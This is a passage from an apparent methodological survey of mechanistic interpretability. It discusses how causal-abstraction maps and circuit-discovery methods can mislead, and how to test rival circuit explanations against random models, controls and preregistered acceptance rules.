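To find out how much of this happens in practice, Sutter and colleagues trained maps of increasing complexity. The simplest maps assigned individual neurons to each variable. The linear maps were rotations, the usual choice in such studies. The non-linear maps were reversible neural networks with up to ten layers.

They started with the task of judging whether two pairs of objects are alike, for which Geiger, Wu and colleagues had found perfect alignment in the first layer and chance-level alignment in the third. Linear maps again did much worse in the third layer, but non-linear maps gave an IIA close to 100 percent in every layer. The earlier conclusion about where the network stores its variables therefore depended on the kind of map. On an untrained network, the most complex maps reached over 80 percent in the best of five runs, compared with 50 percent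 for guessing.

For one algorithm, which stores the first object unchanged and does everything else in one step, every kind of map stayed near 50 percent accuracy. A non-linear map trained on 1.28 million examples could not exceed 55 percent even on those examples, but with only 1,000 training examples it reached over 99 percent on them. So the map could memorise a small set of examples but not one large enough to be useful, and training did not find the theorem's perfect map.

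The IOI experiments used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm had one variable, recording whether the two names recurred in the same or reverse order, and its output was a choice between the names. Only the two largest models learned this task. Non-linear maps nevertheless reached an IIA of 100 percent on randomly initialised models of every size. The fully trained 31M and 70M models, which also could not do the task, scored somewhat lower than their randomly initialised versions.

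Every IIA test involves a swap, so the map can change the activations each time and produce the right answer where the undisturbed network would be wrong. This is how IIA can be perfect on a network that cannot do the task. An IIA well above the network's ordinary accuracy is therefore a warning sign.

The 410M model began to learn IOI at about step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored nearly 100 percent at every checkpoint, including the random starting point. Maps with one or two layers reached 100 percent only later in training. Linear maps' scores rose roughly with the model's own ability and came close to 100 percent only in the fully trained model. This makes linear maps look more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues admit that they cannot justify the intuition formally, and linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did.

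Some of these maps succeeded on random models only late in training, so a null based on random models can mislead if training stops too early. For the random 31M model, the map's loss stayed flat between steps 4,000 and 6,000 of a run of about 7,800 steps, then suddenly dropped. A researcher who stopped at 5,000 steps would have concluded that the map fails on random models, and the trained model would have passed an unfairly easy test.

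In the main experiments, the training and test sentences differed but shared names. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names, the non-linear map failed on the random 410M model but still reached 100 percent on the trained one. Linear maps did reasonably well on the trained model. The non-linear map had evidently learned facts about particular names for the random model, but something more general for the trained one.

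### Restricting the map

Allowing only linear maps is the obvious remedy, and some direct evidence suggests it works. Sutter and colleagues trained networks to use one of two algorithms for the same logical task, so they knew which one was correct. In the layer trained to store the variables, the correct algorithm scored perfectly with linear maps, while the wrong one scored about 75 percent in one network and 65 percent in the other. With non-linear maps, the wrong algorithm scored as well as the correct one, or nearly so.

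But a linear map will miss a variable that the network stores non-linearly, and growing evidence suggests that networks store some variables this way. Sutter and colleagues cite studies that found days of the week arranged in a circle and numbers along a helix. A low IIA with linear maps may therefore mean either that the algorithm is wrong or that the map is too simple.

The conference poster *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* proposes taking constraints from linguistic theory, such as known sound patterns and grammatical dependencies. These constraints would rule out implausible variables, but they don't limit how a map may connect a plausible variable to the activations.

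Linear maps can also make a model appear to use a feature that it doesn't use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) starts with a thought experiment about a language model that makes verbs agree with singular and plural subjects. The thought experiment adds a neuron that records whether the subject is male or female but connects to nothing, so the model behaves exactly as before. A linear map can still combine this neuron with the direction that controls the verb, so that swapping the subject's gender changes "is" to "are". The paper calls the result a parasite feature, in which the map joins a direction that distinguishes the inputs to an unrelated direction that steers the output.

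The kind of linear map affects whether a swap can change the verb. Suppose the gender neuron is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and the verb direction is −1 for both, with positive values producing a plural verb. A rotation has to measure and move activations along the same direction. If that direction lies halfway between gender and verb number, swapping in "woman" raises the verb value by 1, half the difference in gender, to 0, the boundary between singular and plural. A general linear map can measure along one direction and move along another by any amount, so it could raise the verb value by 3, to +2, and make the verb plural. Rotations can still produce parasite features, but only under stricter conditions.

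The experiments used rotations followed by a general linear map on two coordinates. In Pythia-1B, this small addition was enough to make the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural, and the effect on held-out sentences was strong in many layers. Plain rotations had a weaker effect. English verbs do not agree with the subject's gender, so this is a control task in the sense of *CausalGym*.

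The second case, the carried one in two-digit addition, is more troubling because the hypothesis was reasonable. Mueller and colleagues' best IIA for this variable in Llama-3.1 8B was 65 percent, but the slightly more flexible map controlled it well. To check whether the model uses this feature, the team plotted the effect of moving activations to different points in the plane that the map had found. The direction that separated sums with and without a carry was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer by 10. For subject-verb number agreement, which is a real feature, the two corresponding directions could be aligned.

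Removing the plane from the model lowered accuracy on addition from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, whereas accuracy averaged 99.12 percent after removing random planes. The drop is about two and a half times the reported spread of the ten random trials, so the plane may contribute a little. But about 45 percent of random two-digit sums require a carry, so removing something the model relied on for carrying should cause far more errors. The paper acknowledges that other parts of the model might have compensated.

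The most convenient control for such claims is probably to train the same kind of map to make the supposed carry feature change the answer by amounts other than 10. If a map can be trained just as easily to make the carry add 7, success with 10 is weak evidence that the map captures how the model carries.

### Other controls for a trained map

A researcher can report IIA for maps of several levels of complexity, on both the trained model and random ones. Suppose a linear map scores 95 percent on the trained model and typically 52 percent on random models. With a ceiling of 100 percent, it gains 43 of the 48 possible points over the random baseline, or 90 percent. If an eight-layer map scores 100 percent on both, the gain is 0/0, and the perfect score is no evidence for the explanation. Researchers have no agreed rate for trading accuracy against complexity. Sutter and colleagues note that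 researchers on probing debated the same trade-off for years without resolving it.

Comparison with a random model is a good way to catch maps that memorise answers, but it may miss maps that rely on parasite features. These features need one direction that distinguishes the inputs and another that steers the output, and training may create both without connecting them. A map that relies on parasite features could then fit the trained model much better than it fits random models.

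Testing on new inputs has a similar limit. It exposed the map that had memorised names in a random Pythia model, but the map from gender to verb number worked on held-out sentences because its two directions are general properties of the model. More demanding tests change something that the map's training data kept constant, such as the template, the language or the format of the numbers. The size of the change should depend on the claim. An explanation of how a model identifies indirect objects should hold for new names and new sentence structures, while an explanation of its behaviour on one template only needs to hold for new names.

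### Replies from defenders of causal abstraction

Some of the criticism is older than the theorem. In 2024, Makelov, Lange and colleagues described cases in which a swap works by combining a direction that later layers ignore with one that is normally inactive. Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied that a real variable may lie partly along directions that later layers ignore, so a map that uses such directions is not necessarily wrong. *Parasite Features* accepts this possibility but objects that the two directions are causally unrelated.

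We still have to show that they are unrelated, and the paper doesn't fully define what that means. The first case is clear because gender and verb number are unrelated in English. Carrying a one and adding 10 to the answer are related in arithmetic, so the second case depends on the geometry and the removal test. The paper also notes that finding a parasite feature doesn't show that the real one is missing, since the model could store it non-linearly. It recommends using more flexible maps when simple ones fail, and checking them in this way.

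Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem but disagree about what follows from it. They compare it to an old argument in philosophy that, under a loose enough definition of implementation, any physical system implements any computation. They are willing to keep a loose definition, under which a network can implement very many algorithms at once, because the map does give control over the network's output. But they argue that a claim of this kind can be true without explaining anything. They also stress that the most contrived maps were hard to find in practice, even with multi-layer reversible networks.

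In their view, a good explanation has to predict what the network will do on inputs nobody has tried, or after further training. They give the example of a child who can judge whether two shapes match, whether two faces match, and then whether those two judgments agree. If the child really uses this algorithm, replacing the faces with arrows should make no difference as long as the child can tell up from down. If the child fails with arrows, the original test did not show that the child uses the algorithm.

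In this reply, Geiger, Harding and Icard concede most of the practical point, since a high IIA on familiar inputs no longer counts as enough, but they also make a testable claim. They cite work by Huang and colleagues (2025), who used only linear maps and found that locating causal variables helps predict a model's behaviour on variants of a task where other prediction methods can fail. For example, a model that judges whether a price lies between two numbers might receive the price in Turkish lira instead of dollars. A map that had only stored the answers to known swaps would not help with such a prompt. Geiger, Harding and Icard do not recommend linear maps as a general rule, because they expect the right restrictions on maps to vary with the kind of system and task.

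## Comparing the explanation with its rivals

Several circuits can each beat random circuits, randomised models and control tasks. Those comparisons show that an explanation is better than an uninformative alternative, but they don't test it against another good explanation. Researchers call it non-identifiability when several incompatible explanations fit the available evidence equally well. More data of the same kind won't resolve this, so the researcher needs a test for which the explanations predict different results.

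### Two pathways that do the same job

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses a model with only two internal nodes to illustrate the problem. The input X is 0 or 1, nodes A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if A or B is 1, so the output always equals X. To test a circuit, the researcher sets every node outside it to 0. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all give the right output for both inputs. Only the empty circuit fails, because it outputs 0 when X is 1.

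Preferring the smallest circuit rules out {A, B}, the only circuit that describes the whole mechanism, and leaves {A} and {B} tied. Any rule that treats the two nodes alike will leave the same tie, because swapping A and B does not change the model.

But the circuits do disagree about what happens when someone sets a node directly. The table shows the outputs when the input is 0.

| | A set to 1 | B set to 1 |
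|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1 | 1 |
| {A} | 1 | 0 |
| {B} | 0 | 1 |
| {A, B} | 1 | 1 |

In the circuit {B}, node A is already switched off, so setting it to 1 has no effect and the output is wrong. The circuit {A} fails in the same way when the researcher sets B. Only {A, B} matches the model in both tests. Setting A to 1 is an interchange intervention, since A has that value on the other input. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) can therefore distinguish between explanations that score equally on faithfulness, although two incompatible explanations can still both have high IIA.

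Whether the tie matters depends on what the explanation is for. Any of the three circuits predicts the model's output on ordinary inputs. But if someone disables A to switch the behaviour off, the model behaves exactly as before.

Adding a test can rule out explanations that fit all the earlier tests perfectly, but it can't bring back any that failed. In a real model, it is hard to know which test to add, because redundant pathways may take over only in some contexts. Finding interventions that separate these pathways remains an open problem.

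### Every explanation of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check the candidate explanations one by one. Most had two inputs and two narrow hidden layers, and learned a logical function such as XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1.

The team searched for explanations in two ways. In the circuit-first search, they ran each subnetwork on its own, kept those that made no errors, and listed every consistent way to read the neurons as logic gates. In the algorithm-first search, they started from a formula for XOR and looked for neurons that matched its intermediate steps with an IIA of 100 percent.

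In one network with three neurons in each hidden layer, 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly. They had an average of 536 possible readings each, about 45,500 in total. With only two formulas, the algorithm-first search found 159 perfect mappings in the same network, including some for each formula.

When the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2 percent had exactly one mapping. The circuit counts are lower bounds because the team searched only circuits that left out more than 30 percent of the components.

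However, some of these explanations hardly differ. In a network that the team describes in detail, 4 of 56 formulas for XOR passed. One of the four is "at least one input is 1, and not both are", and another is "it is not true that both are 1 or neither is". Both use the same neurons, but a neuron that means "at least one" in the first formula means "neither" in the second, with 0 and 1 exchanged. The other two formulas are a similar pair with a redundant step added, so the four are closer to one algorithm, with and without that step, than to four different ones. There is more real ambiguity about location, since either of two neurons in the first hidden layer can serve as "at least one".

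XOR also has just four possible inputs, so a subnetwork can pass by matching the network on those. Fewer subnetworks might pass if the behaviour were richer. The number of explanations fell when a network had to compute several functions at once, up to four, perhaps because it had fewer neurons to spare. But in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' part of the computation.

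Méloux and colleagues also found multiple explanations in untrained random networks that happened to compute a logic gate, which shows that the ambiguity does not depend on training. Because these networks compute the gate, an explanation of how they do so may be correct, unlike one that a circuit search finds in a random network that can't do the task.

One could reply that explanations need not be unique. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different entities but make identical predictions. On this view, an explanation only has to be useful for prediction or control. The comparison with physics is imperfect, because a researcher can set any neuron in a network to any value, and two explanations that place the same step in different neurons will usually predict different results.

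### Different circuits from the same search

Researchers can't enumerate all the circuits in a language model, but they can run a circuit search repeatedly and compare the results. Bayat Makou and colleagues did this with a copying task. Each prompt has five tokens, a target token, ten distracting tokens and then the same five tokens again. The model should continue with the target.

They drew the tokens from four bands, from rare to common in the models' training data, and added a control condition that mixed the bands. They ran ACDC 75 times, using three prompt samples per condition for each of five Pythia models, which ranged from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. All 75 circuits outscored their random counterparts, so this comparison gives no reason to prefer one circuit over another.

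The circuits nevertheless looked different. The average overlap, as a share of the two circuits' combined edges, ranged from 79 percent for circuits from the same band in the smallest model to 37 percent for circuits from different bands in the largest. In every model, circuits from the same band overlapped 1 to 3 percentage points more than circuits from different bands. These differences alone don't show that the models copy rare and common words by different mechanisms.

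If the edges found in only one condition were specialized for it, those found only for rare words should help mainly with rare words. To test this, researchers started with the edges common to all five conditions, added the edges found only in one, and measured how much accuracy improved. In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 76 points on their own condition and by 73 points on the others, so 97 percent of the benefit transferred. In the smallest model, the gains were 12 and 10 points, and 81 percent transferred. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 1 to 3 points. In a smaller replication on subject-verb agreement, 94 to 99 percent of the benefit transferred.

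Circuits from different samples of the same band were nearly interchangeable. On average, they were 99 to 102 percent as accurate on each other's prompts as on their own. But in the largest model, only 21 to 27 percent of the edges for a given band appeared in all three of its circuits.

Circuits from different bands were less interchangeable, especially in the largest model. Its circuits for rarer tokens got 92 percent of common-token prompts right, but its circuits for common tokens got only 72 percent of rarer-token prompts right. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, because the circuits for rarer tokens are larger and contain most of the edges in the circuits for common tokens. The model may well have a single copying mechanism, but if so, the smaller circuits leave out parts of it needed to copy rarer tokens.

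The team also swapped activations at the final token position between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped-in prompt at least 94 percent of the time. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because in three of the five models the swaps worked best at or near the last layer, where the activations already contain the answer. The result shows that the model stores the answer in the same format for rare and common tokens, but not how it arrived at that answer.

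Keeping all the outgoing edges of each component inflated accuracy by up to 85 points and would have hidden most of these differences. This scoring is particularly unsuitable for comparing rivals because two circuits that differ only in the edges between their components become the same circuit.

### Checking that the comparison can find two mechanisms

When rivals seem interchangeable, the test may have been unable to tell them apart. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two known mechanisms. Each prompt starts with one of two cue tokens. After one cue, the model has to copy a token from earlier in the prompt. After the other, it has to look up the final token in a memorised table and ignore everything between the cue and that token.

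Seven of the models learned both rules. In six of these, direct ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and the table depended on MLPs, so the team ran the same search and comparisons on those six. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79 percent. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 21 percent, not much more than the 14 percent expected from their sizes alone. Adding the edges specific to one rule did not improve accuracy on the other.

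The analysis can therefore detect two mechanisms as different as these. Real rivals may be much more alike, and the control does not show that the same tests would detect two copying mechanisms that share most of their attention heads.

### When the worse circuit scores higher

A circuit may score worse on faithfulness than a rival that is clearly inferior. To find out how often this happens, Geng and colleagues built rivals the same size as published circuits by removing k edges at random and adding k from outside the circuit. They used 30 random seeds at each of several values of k, from a single edge to 75 percent of the circuit, and fixed the list of rivals before scoring any. They measured faithfulness on 100 prompts, using the KL divergence between the outputs of the circuit and the full model. On 100 other prompts, they measured how often each circuit under resampling gave the model's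 answer or, for the greater-than task, a valid answer.

A ranking is wrong if the circuit with the better faithfulness score does worse on the held-out prompts. The table compares the published circuits with 180 rivals per task. The last column gives the average held-out performance, in percentage points, that a researcher would lose by following a wrong ranking.

| Task | Ablation used for faithfulness | Wrong rankings | Average loss |
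|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Resampling | 4.4% | 0.3 |
| IOI | Mean | 33.9% | 6.6 |
| IOI | Zero | 3.9% | 1.5 |
| Greater-than | Resampling | 1.7% | 0.3 |
| Greater-than | Mean | 1.7% | 0.3 |
| Greater-than | Zero | 55.6% | 26.2 |

Mean ablation ranked circuits badly on IOI and well on greater-than, while zero ablation did the reverse. An ablation that ranks circuits correctly on one task therefore may not do so on another.

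The same thing happened in models whose correct circuit is known because researchers built it in. In one such model, zero ablation ranked rivals above the correct circuit in 72 percent of comparisons. On average, those rivals agreed with the full model 61 percentage points less often than the correct circuit did.

Using several metrics doesn't reliably prevent mistakes either. Geng and colleagues also scored the circuits by logit difference and probability difference. In about 4 percent of the comparisons between edited circuits in pretrained models, all three metrics ranked the worse circuit above the better one. In two fifths of those cases, choosing the worse circuit meant a loss of at least 5 points.

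Rivals made by random edits are often weak. Replacing 20 percent of the IOI circuit's edges reduced agreement with the model from 99 to 66 percent. Rivals produced by search methods are usually closer in quality, so ranking them by faithfulness is wrong more often, but the resulting losses are smaller. In pretrained models under resampling, the search method with the most wrong rankings (24 percent) had an average loss of only 1.1 points, or about one prompt in a test set of 100. Many of these pairs are therefore practically tied.

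Testing a circuit on held-out inputs can show that it is bad, but cannot identify the mechanism the model uses. In the two-pathway model, for example, the circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} would all agree with the full model on every new input.

### Circuits that fail on a variant of their own task

A circuit may also do well on the researcher's prompts and fail on other prompts for the same task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* tested this with 32 variants of four tasks. The variants changed the wording, complexity or subject matter but not the rule that determines the answer. One IOI variant, for instance, has three people instead of two.

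The study searched for a circuit on each variant and scored it on related variants. It counted a transfer as a failure if the circuit was less faithful than the other variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain. Of 136 pairs of variants across three models, circuits transferred in both directions for 43, in only one direction for 86 and in neither for 7.

The drop can be large. In one task, the prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks what a particular box contains. The study used questions about the first object to find a circuit in Qwen2.5-7B. The circuit scored 93 percent on such questions but 27 percent on questions about the eighth object.

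A circuit can fail to transfer even when the model uses the same mechanism, if the circuit lacks parts that the original prompts did not require. This seems to have happened with common and rare tokens in the Pythia models. The many one-way transfers fit this explanation. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are better evidence of separate mechanisms, but they make up only about 5 percent of the total.

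Edge overlap was a poor guide to transfer. The median overlap was 54 percent for pairs that transferred in both directions, 55 percent for pairs that transferred in one, and 45 percent for pairs that transferred in neither. The Pythia circuits transferred fairly well with even less overlap, so researchers should test circuits on each other's prompts instead of inferring transfer from shared edges.

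A single faithful circuit can also combine two mechanisms. The study ran one search in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on an equal mix of addition problems and questions about boxes. The resulting circuit scored 92 percent on addition and 70 percent on boxes. The circuit for addition alone scored minus 17 percent on boxes, and the circuit for boxes alone scored 12 percent on addition. The mixed circuit shared 15 percent of its edges with only the addition circuit, 55 percent with only the box circuit and 28 percent with both.

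An obvious rival to the hypothesis that a task uses one circuit is that different prompts use different circuits. Researchers can test this by splitting the prompts into two groups, finding a circuit for each group, and scoring each circuit on both groups. If they don't know how to split the prompts, they can group them by which edges the attribution method marks as important, as the study did.

### Building rivals and finding where they disagree

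A fair comparison needs rivals that could plausibly win. There are several ways to get them:

- Run the search again with other prompts, another random seed or another method.
- Remove a group of components whose role is in doubt, such as the negative name mover heads in the IOI circuit.
- Combine two circuits that both work. In the two-pathway model, this turns {A} and {B} into the correct answer.
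- For an algorithm, keep the location and change the variable, or keep the variable and change the location.

Each rival should get the same prompts, ablation and tuning as the favoured explanation, since a carelessly built rival will fit worse for reasons unrelated to whether its hypothesis is right. The circuits being compared should also be the same size where possible. When they can't be, as with {A} and {A, B}, the researcher should report both sizes and not automatically prefer the smaller circuit.

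The next step is to find tests on which the rivals make different predictions. For algorithms, the researcher can work these out in advance. Suppose certain features in a model seem to store the carried one when it adds two numbers. One rival is that they store the full sum of the units digits, and another is that they have no effect on the answer. With 17 + 25 as the base input, swapping in the features' values from another sum should give these answers:

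| Source input | If they store the carry | If they store the sum of the units | If they have no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 + 26 | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| 38 + 46 | 42 | 44 | 42 |
| 30 + 47 | 32 | 37 | 42 |

The source 16 + 26 doesn't distinguish the three explanations because they all predict 42, but a single swap with the source 30 + 47 separates all three.

The most promising components to intervene on are those that only one of the rival circuits contains. The researcher changes such a component in the full model and checks which circuit predicts the effect. It also helps to run both circuits on a large pool of prompts and look for a pattern in the ones where their answers differ. In the pruned pronoun circuits, for example, same-gender prompts exposed the shortcut. If there is a pattern, the researcher should write new prompts that fit it and score the rivals on those, because the original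 prompts were picked for producing different answers.

### Scoring the difference

Most prompts may not distinguish the rivals. Suppose a candidate circuit and its rival give the same answer on 950 of 1,000 prompts, and that answer matches the full model's on 860 of them. On the other 50 prompts, the candidate matches the model 40 times and the rival 10 times. Their overall scores are then 90 and 87 percent, but on the prompts where they differ they score 80 and 20 percent. Both comparisons are worth reporting, since the overall scores show how much the choice of circuit matters for typical prompts, and the scores on the 50 prompts show which circuit is closer to the model when the two disagree.

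Because both circuits face the same prompts, the researcher should subtract their scores prompt by prompt and calculate the uncertainty of the differences. With n independent prompts, an average difference of d̄ and a standard deviation of the differences of s_d, an approximate 95 percent confidence interval is

$$\bar{d} \pm 1.96\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}}$$

In this example, each prompt contributes 1 if only the candidate matches the model, −1 if only the rival does, and 0 otherwise. The average difference is 3 points, with an interval from 1.6 to 4.4. If the researcher treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of prompts, the interval would run from 0.2 to 5.8.

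Pairing can help much more with graded scores. Suppose each circuit's gap to the full model varies across 100 prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the two circuits' gaps have a correlation of 0.9 because hard prompts are hard for both. If one circuit's average gap is smaller by 0.10, the paired interval for the difference runs from 0.06 to 0.14. The unpaired interval runs from −0.04 to 0.24, which includes zero, so it would not establish which circuit fits better.

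Geng and colleagues use a bootstrap, which also works when the differences aren't normally distributed. They draw prompts with replacement, keeping both circuits' scores for each prompt together, then recompute the difference, and repeat this 10,000 times. Each prompt has three partners for resampling, so before the bootstrap they average each prompt's scores over the three runs to avoid counting them as separate observations. When prompts share templates, the researcher should draw whole templates, with all their prompts, instead of individual prompts.

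### When several explanations survive

With more than two rivals, the researcher can compare every pair of explanations, correct for the number of comparisons, and discard any explanation that is significantly worse than another. Five explanations make ten pairs, so a Bonferroni correction at the 0.05 level requires a p-value of 0.005 or less for each pair. With too few prompts, the researcher can discard fewer explanations and so can claim less. This is an advantage over the independence and equivalence tests, in which a lack of data makes a circuit more likely to pass.

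*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the explanations that survive testing instead of choosing one. If a researcher has tested the two-pathway model only on ordinary inputs, the researcher should conclude that either pathway is enough and that the data don't show which one the model uses. A paper should also list the rivals it tested, since the surviving set can only contain explanations that somebody proposed.

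A long list of surviving circuits is hard to use, and the edges that most of them share summarize it better than the edges that all of them share, provided that the researcher also scores the combined circuit. {A} and {B}, for example, have nothing in common, so their intersection is the empty circuit, the only one that doesn't work. Intersecting circuits also lost accuracy in the Pythia models. The edges common to all five conditions kept 71 percent of the full circuits' accuracy in the smallest model but only 14 percent in the largest, probably because larger models have more alternative routes and each search kept different ones. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99 percent of the missing accuracy in every model except the smallest, where Bayat Makou and colleagues considered the estimate too unstable to use.

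## Setting an acceptance rule and checking it on known circuits

An acceptance rule specifies, before any results exist, which results would support which claim. This prevents a researcher who has run several comparisons from choosing a claim to fit the results.

### Writing the rule

Suppose a model chooses between two answers and is right 97 percent of the time. A researcher plans to find a circuit by training a mask over the model's neurons, and first writes down the following:

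1. Claim: the circuit performs the task because of which neurons it contains and because of what the model learned in training.
2. Score: accuracy, with everything outside the circuit resampled. Accuracy has the same meaning in a randomised model, which normalised faithfulness does not.
3. Data: one set of prompts for the search, another for choosing its settings, and 1,000 new prompts for the final test.
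4. Nulls: 100 random circuits of the same size, and 20 fully randomised models with the whole search repeated on each. The circuit has to reach a p-value of 0.05 against both.
5. Smallest gain that matters: half of the distance from the average null score to the full model's score.
6. Rival: an equally large circuit from a different search method with the same prompts and tuning.

The claim has two parts, and the rule accepts it only if the circuit passes a test against each null hypothesis. This rule needs no correction for multiple tests, because if either null hypothesis is true, the circuit has at most a 5 percent chance of passing that test, and so at most a 5 percent chance of passing both. A researcher who would publish after passing either test alone does need a correction. With two tests, the Bonferroni correction lowers the required p-value to 0.025, which takes at least 39 randomised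 models to reach.

Extra requirements also make it harder for a correct circuit to pass. A circuit with a 90 percent chance of passing each of four independent comparisons has only a 66 percent chance of passing all four. The rule should therefore include only the comparisons needed to support the claim being made about the circuit.

The third item takes some planning. Geng and colleagues use separate sets of prompts for the search, the averages in mean ablation, faithfulness, and held-out behaviour. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* searches on 1,000 prompts and tests on 200. A score of 93 percent has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points with 200 test prompts and about 1.6 with 1,000. Mueller and colleagues also keep a test set hidden from the people who submit circuits. For IOI, it contains names and objects that do not occur in the public data.

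### Applying it

The search returns a circuit that scores 0.93 on the test prompts. The rival scores 0.92.

| Null | Null scores | p-value | Gain over the null |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.50 | | 0.43/0.47 = 91% |
| 100 random circuits | 0.58 at most | 0.0099 | About 90% or more |
| Search on 20 randomised models | Average 0.78, highest 0.90 | 0.048 | 0.15/0.19 = 79% |

A researcher using a fixed cutoff of 90 percent would accept the circuit if they measured its gain over guessing, but reject it if they measured its gain over the randomised models. The second gain is lower because the search reaches 0.78 even on models that have learned nothing. So 28 of the 43 points by which the circuit beats guessing require no training.

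Both p-values are the lowest possible for the number of draws, so they do not show how narrow each pass was, but the scores give a better indication. If the scores are roughly normal, a highest score of 0.90 among 20 suggests a standard deviation of about 0.06, and about one randomised model in 100 would reach 0.93. With 99 randomised models, the p-value would probably be between 0.01 and 0.03.

The gain of 79 percent is also an estimate. The circuit's true accuracy could be as low as 0.914, and the true average for randomised models could be as high as 0.81. If both were true, the gain would be 65 percent, still above the required 50 percent.

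The results don't show whether the candidate is more accurate than the rival. Only one of the two circuits is right on 104 of the 1,000 prompts, the candidate on 57 of these and the rival on 47. The candidate's accuracy is therefore 0.01 higher, but the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from −0.01 to 0.03. If the true difference is 0.01, the researcher would need about 8,000 prompts for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Intervening on neurons that only one of the circuits contains would probably do more to distinguish the two circuits, with less work.

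| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The choice of neurons matters, and not just their number | Supported |
| The score depends partly on what the model learned | Supported, though one randomised model came close |
| The circuit is more accurate than its rival | Not supported |
| The two circuits' accuracies differ by less than 0.03 | Supported, if the rule named this margin beforehand |
| The model needs this circuit for the task | Not tested, because nobody removed the circuit |
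| The search would fail on a meaningless task | Not tested, because nobody ran a control task |

The researcher can publish the claim as registered. A title such as "The circuit for this task" would overstate it, because the rival may explain the task equally well and may work differently.

### How much the search itself varies

The margin around 0.93 covers only the uncertainty from the choice of test prompts. It leaves out the uncertainty from the search, which might have returned a different circuit on other prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this second source for gradient attribution on three tasks (IOI, greater-than and subject-verb agreement) in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. In the main experiment, they drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts with replacement and repeated the whole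 search on each.

They measured the overlap between the resulting circuits as the share of two circuits' combined edges that appear in both. They also measured how often a circuit's output differs from the full model's, which they call circuit error.

| What changed between searches | Average overlap | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts redrawn with replacement | 56% | 44% |
| New datasets of the same kind | 79% | 30% |
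| Prompts paraphrased | 80% | 15% |

The lower error in the last row is not directly comparable to the others because that row leaves out subject-verb agreement, where circuits in one of the Llama models had errors of about 75 percent.

The variation starts with the individual edges. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of ablating one edge has a standard deviation across prompts of about half its average. The gradient estimate of that effect often has a standard deviation larger than its average. The search then keeps the edges whose estimates are above a cutoff, so small changes in the estimates move edges in and out of the circuit.

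The circuit found also depends on the search settings. For the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, two variants of the same attribution method returned circuits of 10 and 28 edges that shared only three edges, an overlap of 8.6 percent. Their errors were 20 and 19 percent, so the score gives no reason to prefer either. The difference in size explains part of the low overlap, since a 10-edge circuit entirely inside the 28-edge one would overlap with it by only 36 percent.

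These results probably overstate the problem for circuits that would pass an acceptance rule. On IOI, the same Llama model's circuits had 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on 69 to 82 percent of prompts, so they were not good explanations. More complete circuits may vary less, or vary in ways that hardly affect their behaviour, as with the Pythia copying circuits that worked almost equally well on each other's prompts.

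Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap exceeds 80 percent over at least 100 resampled datasets. The threshold is another round number, and overlap measures only which edges recur. Scoring all the resampled circuits on the same test prompts is more useful. In the invented example, suppose the middle 95 of 100 such circuits score between 0.89 and 0.94. At 0.89, the gain over the randomised models is 58 percent, so the claim would hold even if the search had been unlucky. But the researcher may replace the original circuit with the best of the 100 only if each randomised model also gets 100 searches.

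*Certified Circuits* (2026) builds stability into the search instead. It runs a discovery method on many randomly edited versions of the dataset and uses the combined results to decide whether each component belongs in the circuit. It proves that a limited number of edits to the dataset cannot change the decision. This guarantee is useful, but a biased method could still return the same wrong circuit every time.

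### Known circuits as a test of the rule

Each test in the rule has a guaranteed false-positive rate against its own null hypothesis, but that does not show how often the whole rule accepts an incorrect circuit. A circuit with half the right edges might beat every random circuit, and rejecting the null hypothesis would then be correct. Accepting the circuit would be an error only if the rule let the researcher call it the mechanism. Measuring such errors requires applying the rule to both correct and incorrect circuits in models whose true circuits are known.

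Shi and colleagues tested two models of this kind, compiled with Tracr, a tool that turns programs into transformer weights. One program reverses a sequence of tokens, and the other computes the proportion of tokens that are the letter x. Both circuits match their models by design, and both passed the independence and minimality tests.

Two cases are not enough to calibrate a rule. A rule that wrongly rejects 77 percent of correct circuits still has a 5 percent chance of accepting two in a row. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a rule wrongly rejects fewer than 5 percent of correct circuits would require it to accept 59 correct circuits in a row. Since both circuits were correct, they also provide no evidence about how often the tests accept wrong ones.

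Compiled models are also unusually easy. Most of their weights and activations are zero, so an edge outside the circuit often has nothing to carry. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, made more realistic models by training new transformers to follow known circuits. Their collection has 86 models, of which 85 follow compiled programs and one follows a simplified version of the IOI circuit. The training penalises a model for three things:

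- It gives a wrong answer on an ordinary input.
- Swapping an activation inside the circuit between two inputs does not change the output as the program predicts.
- Swapping an activation outside the circuit changes the output.

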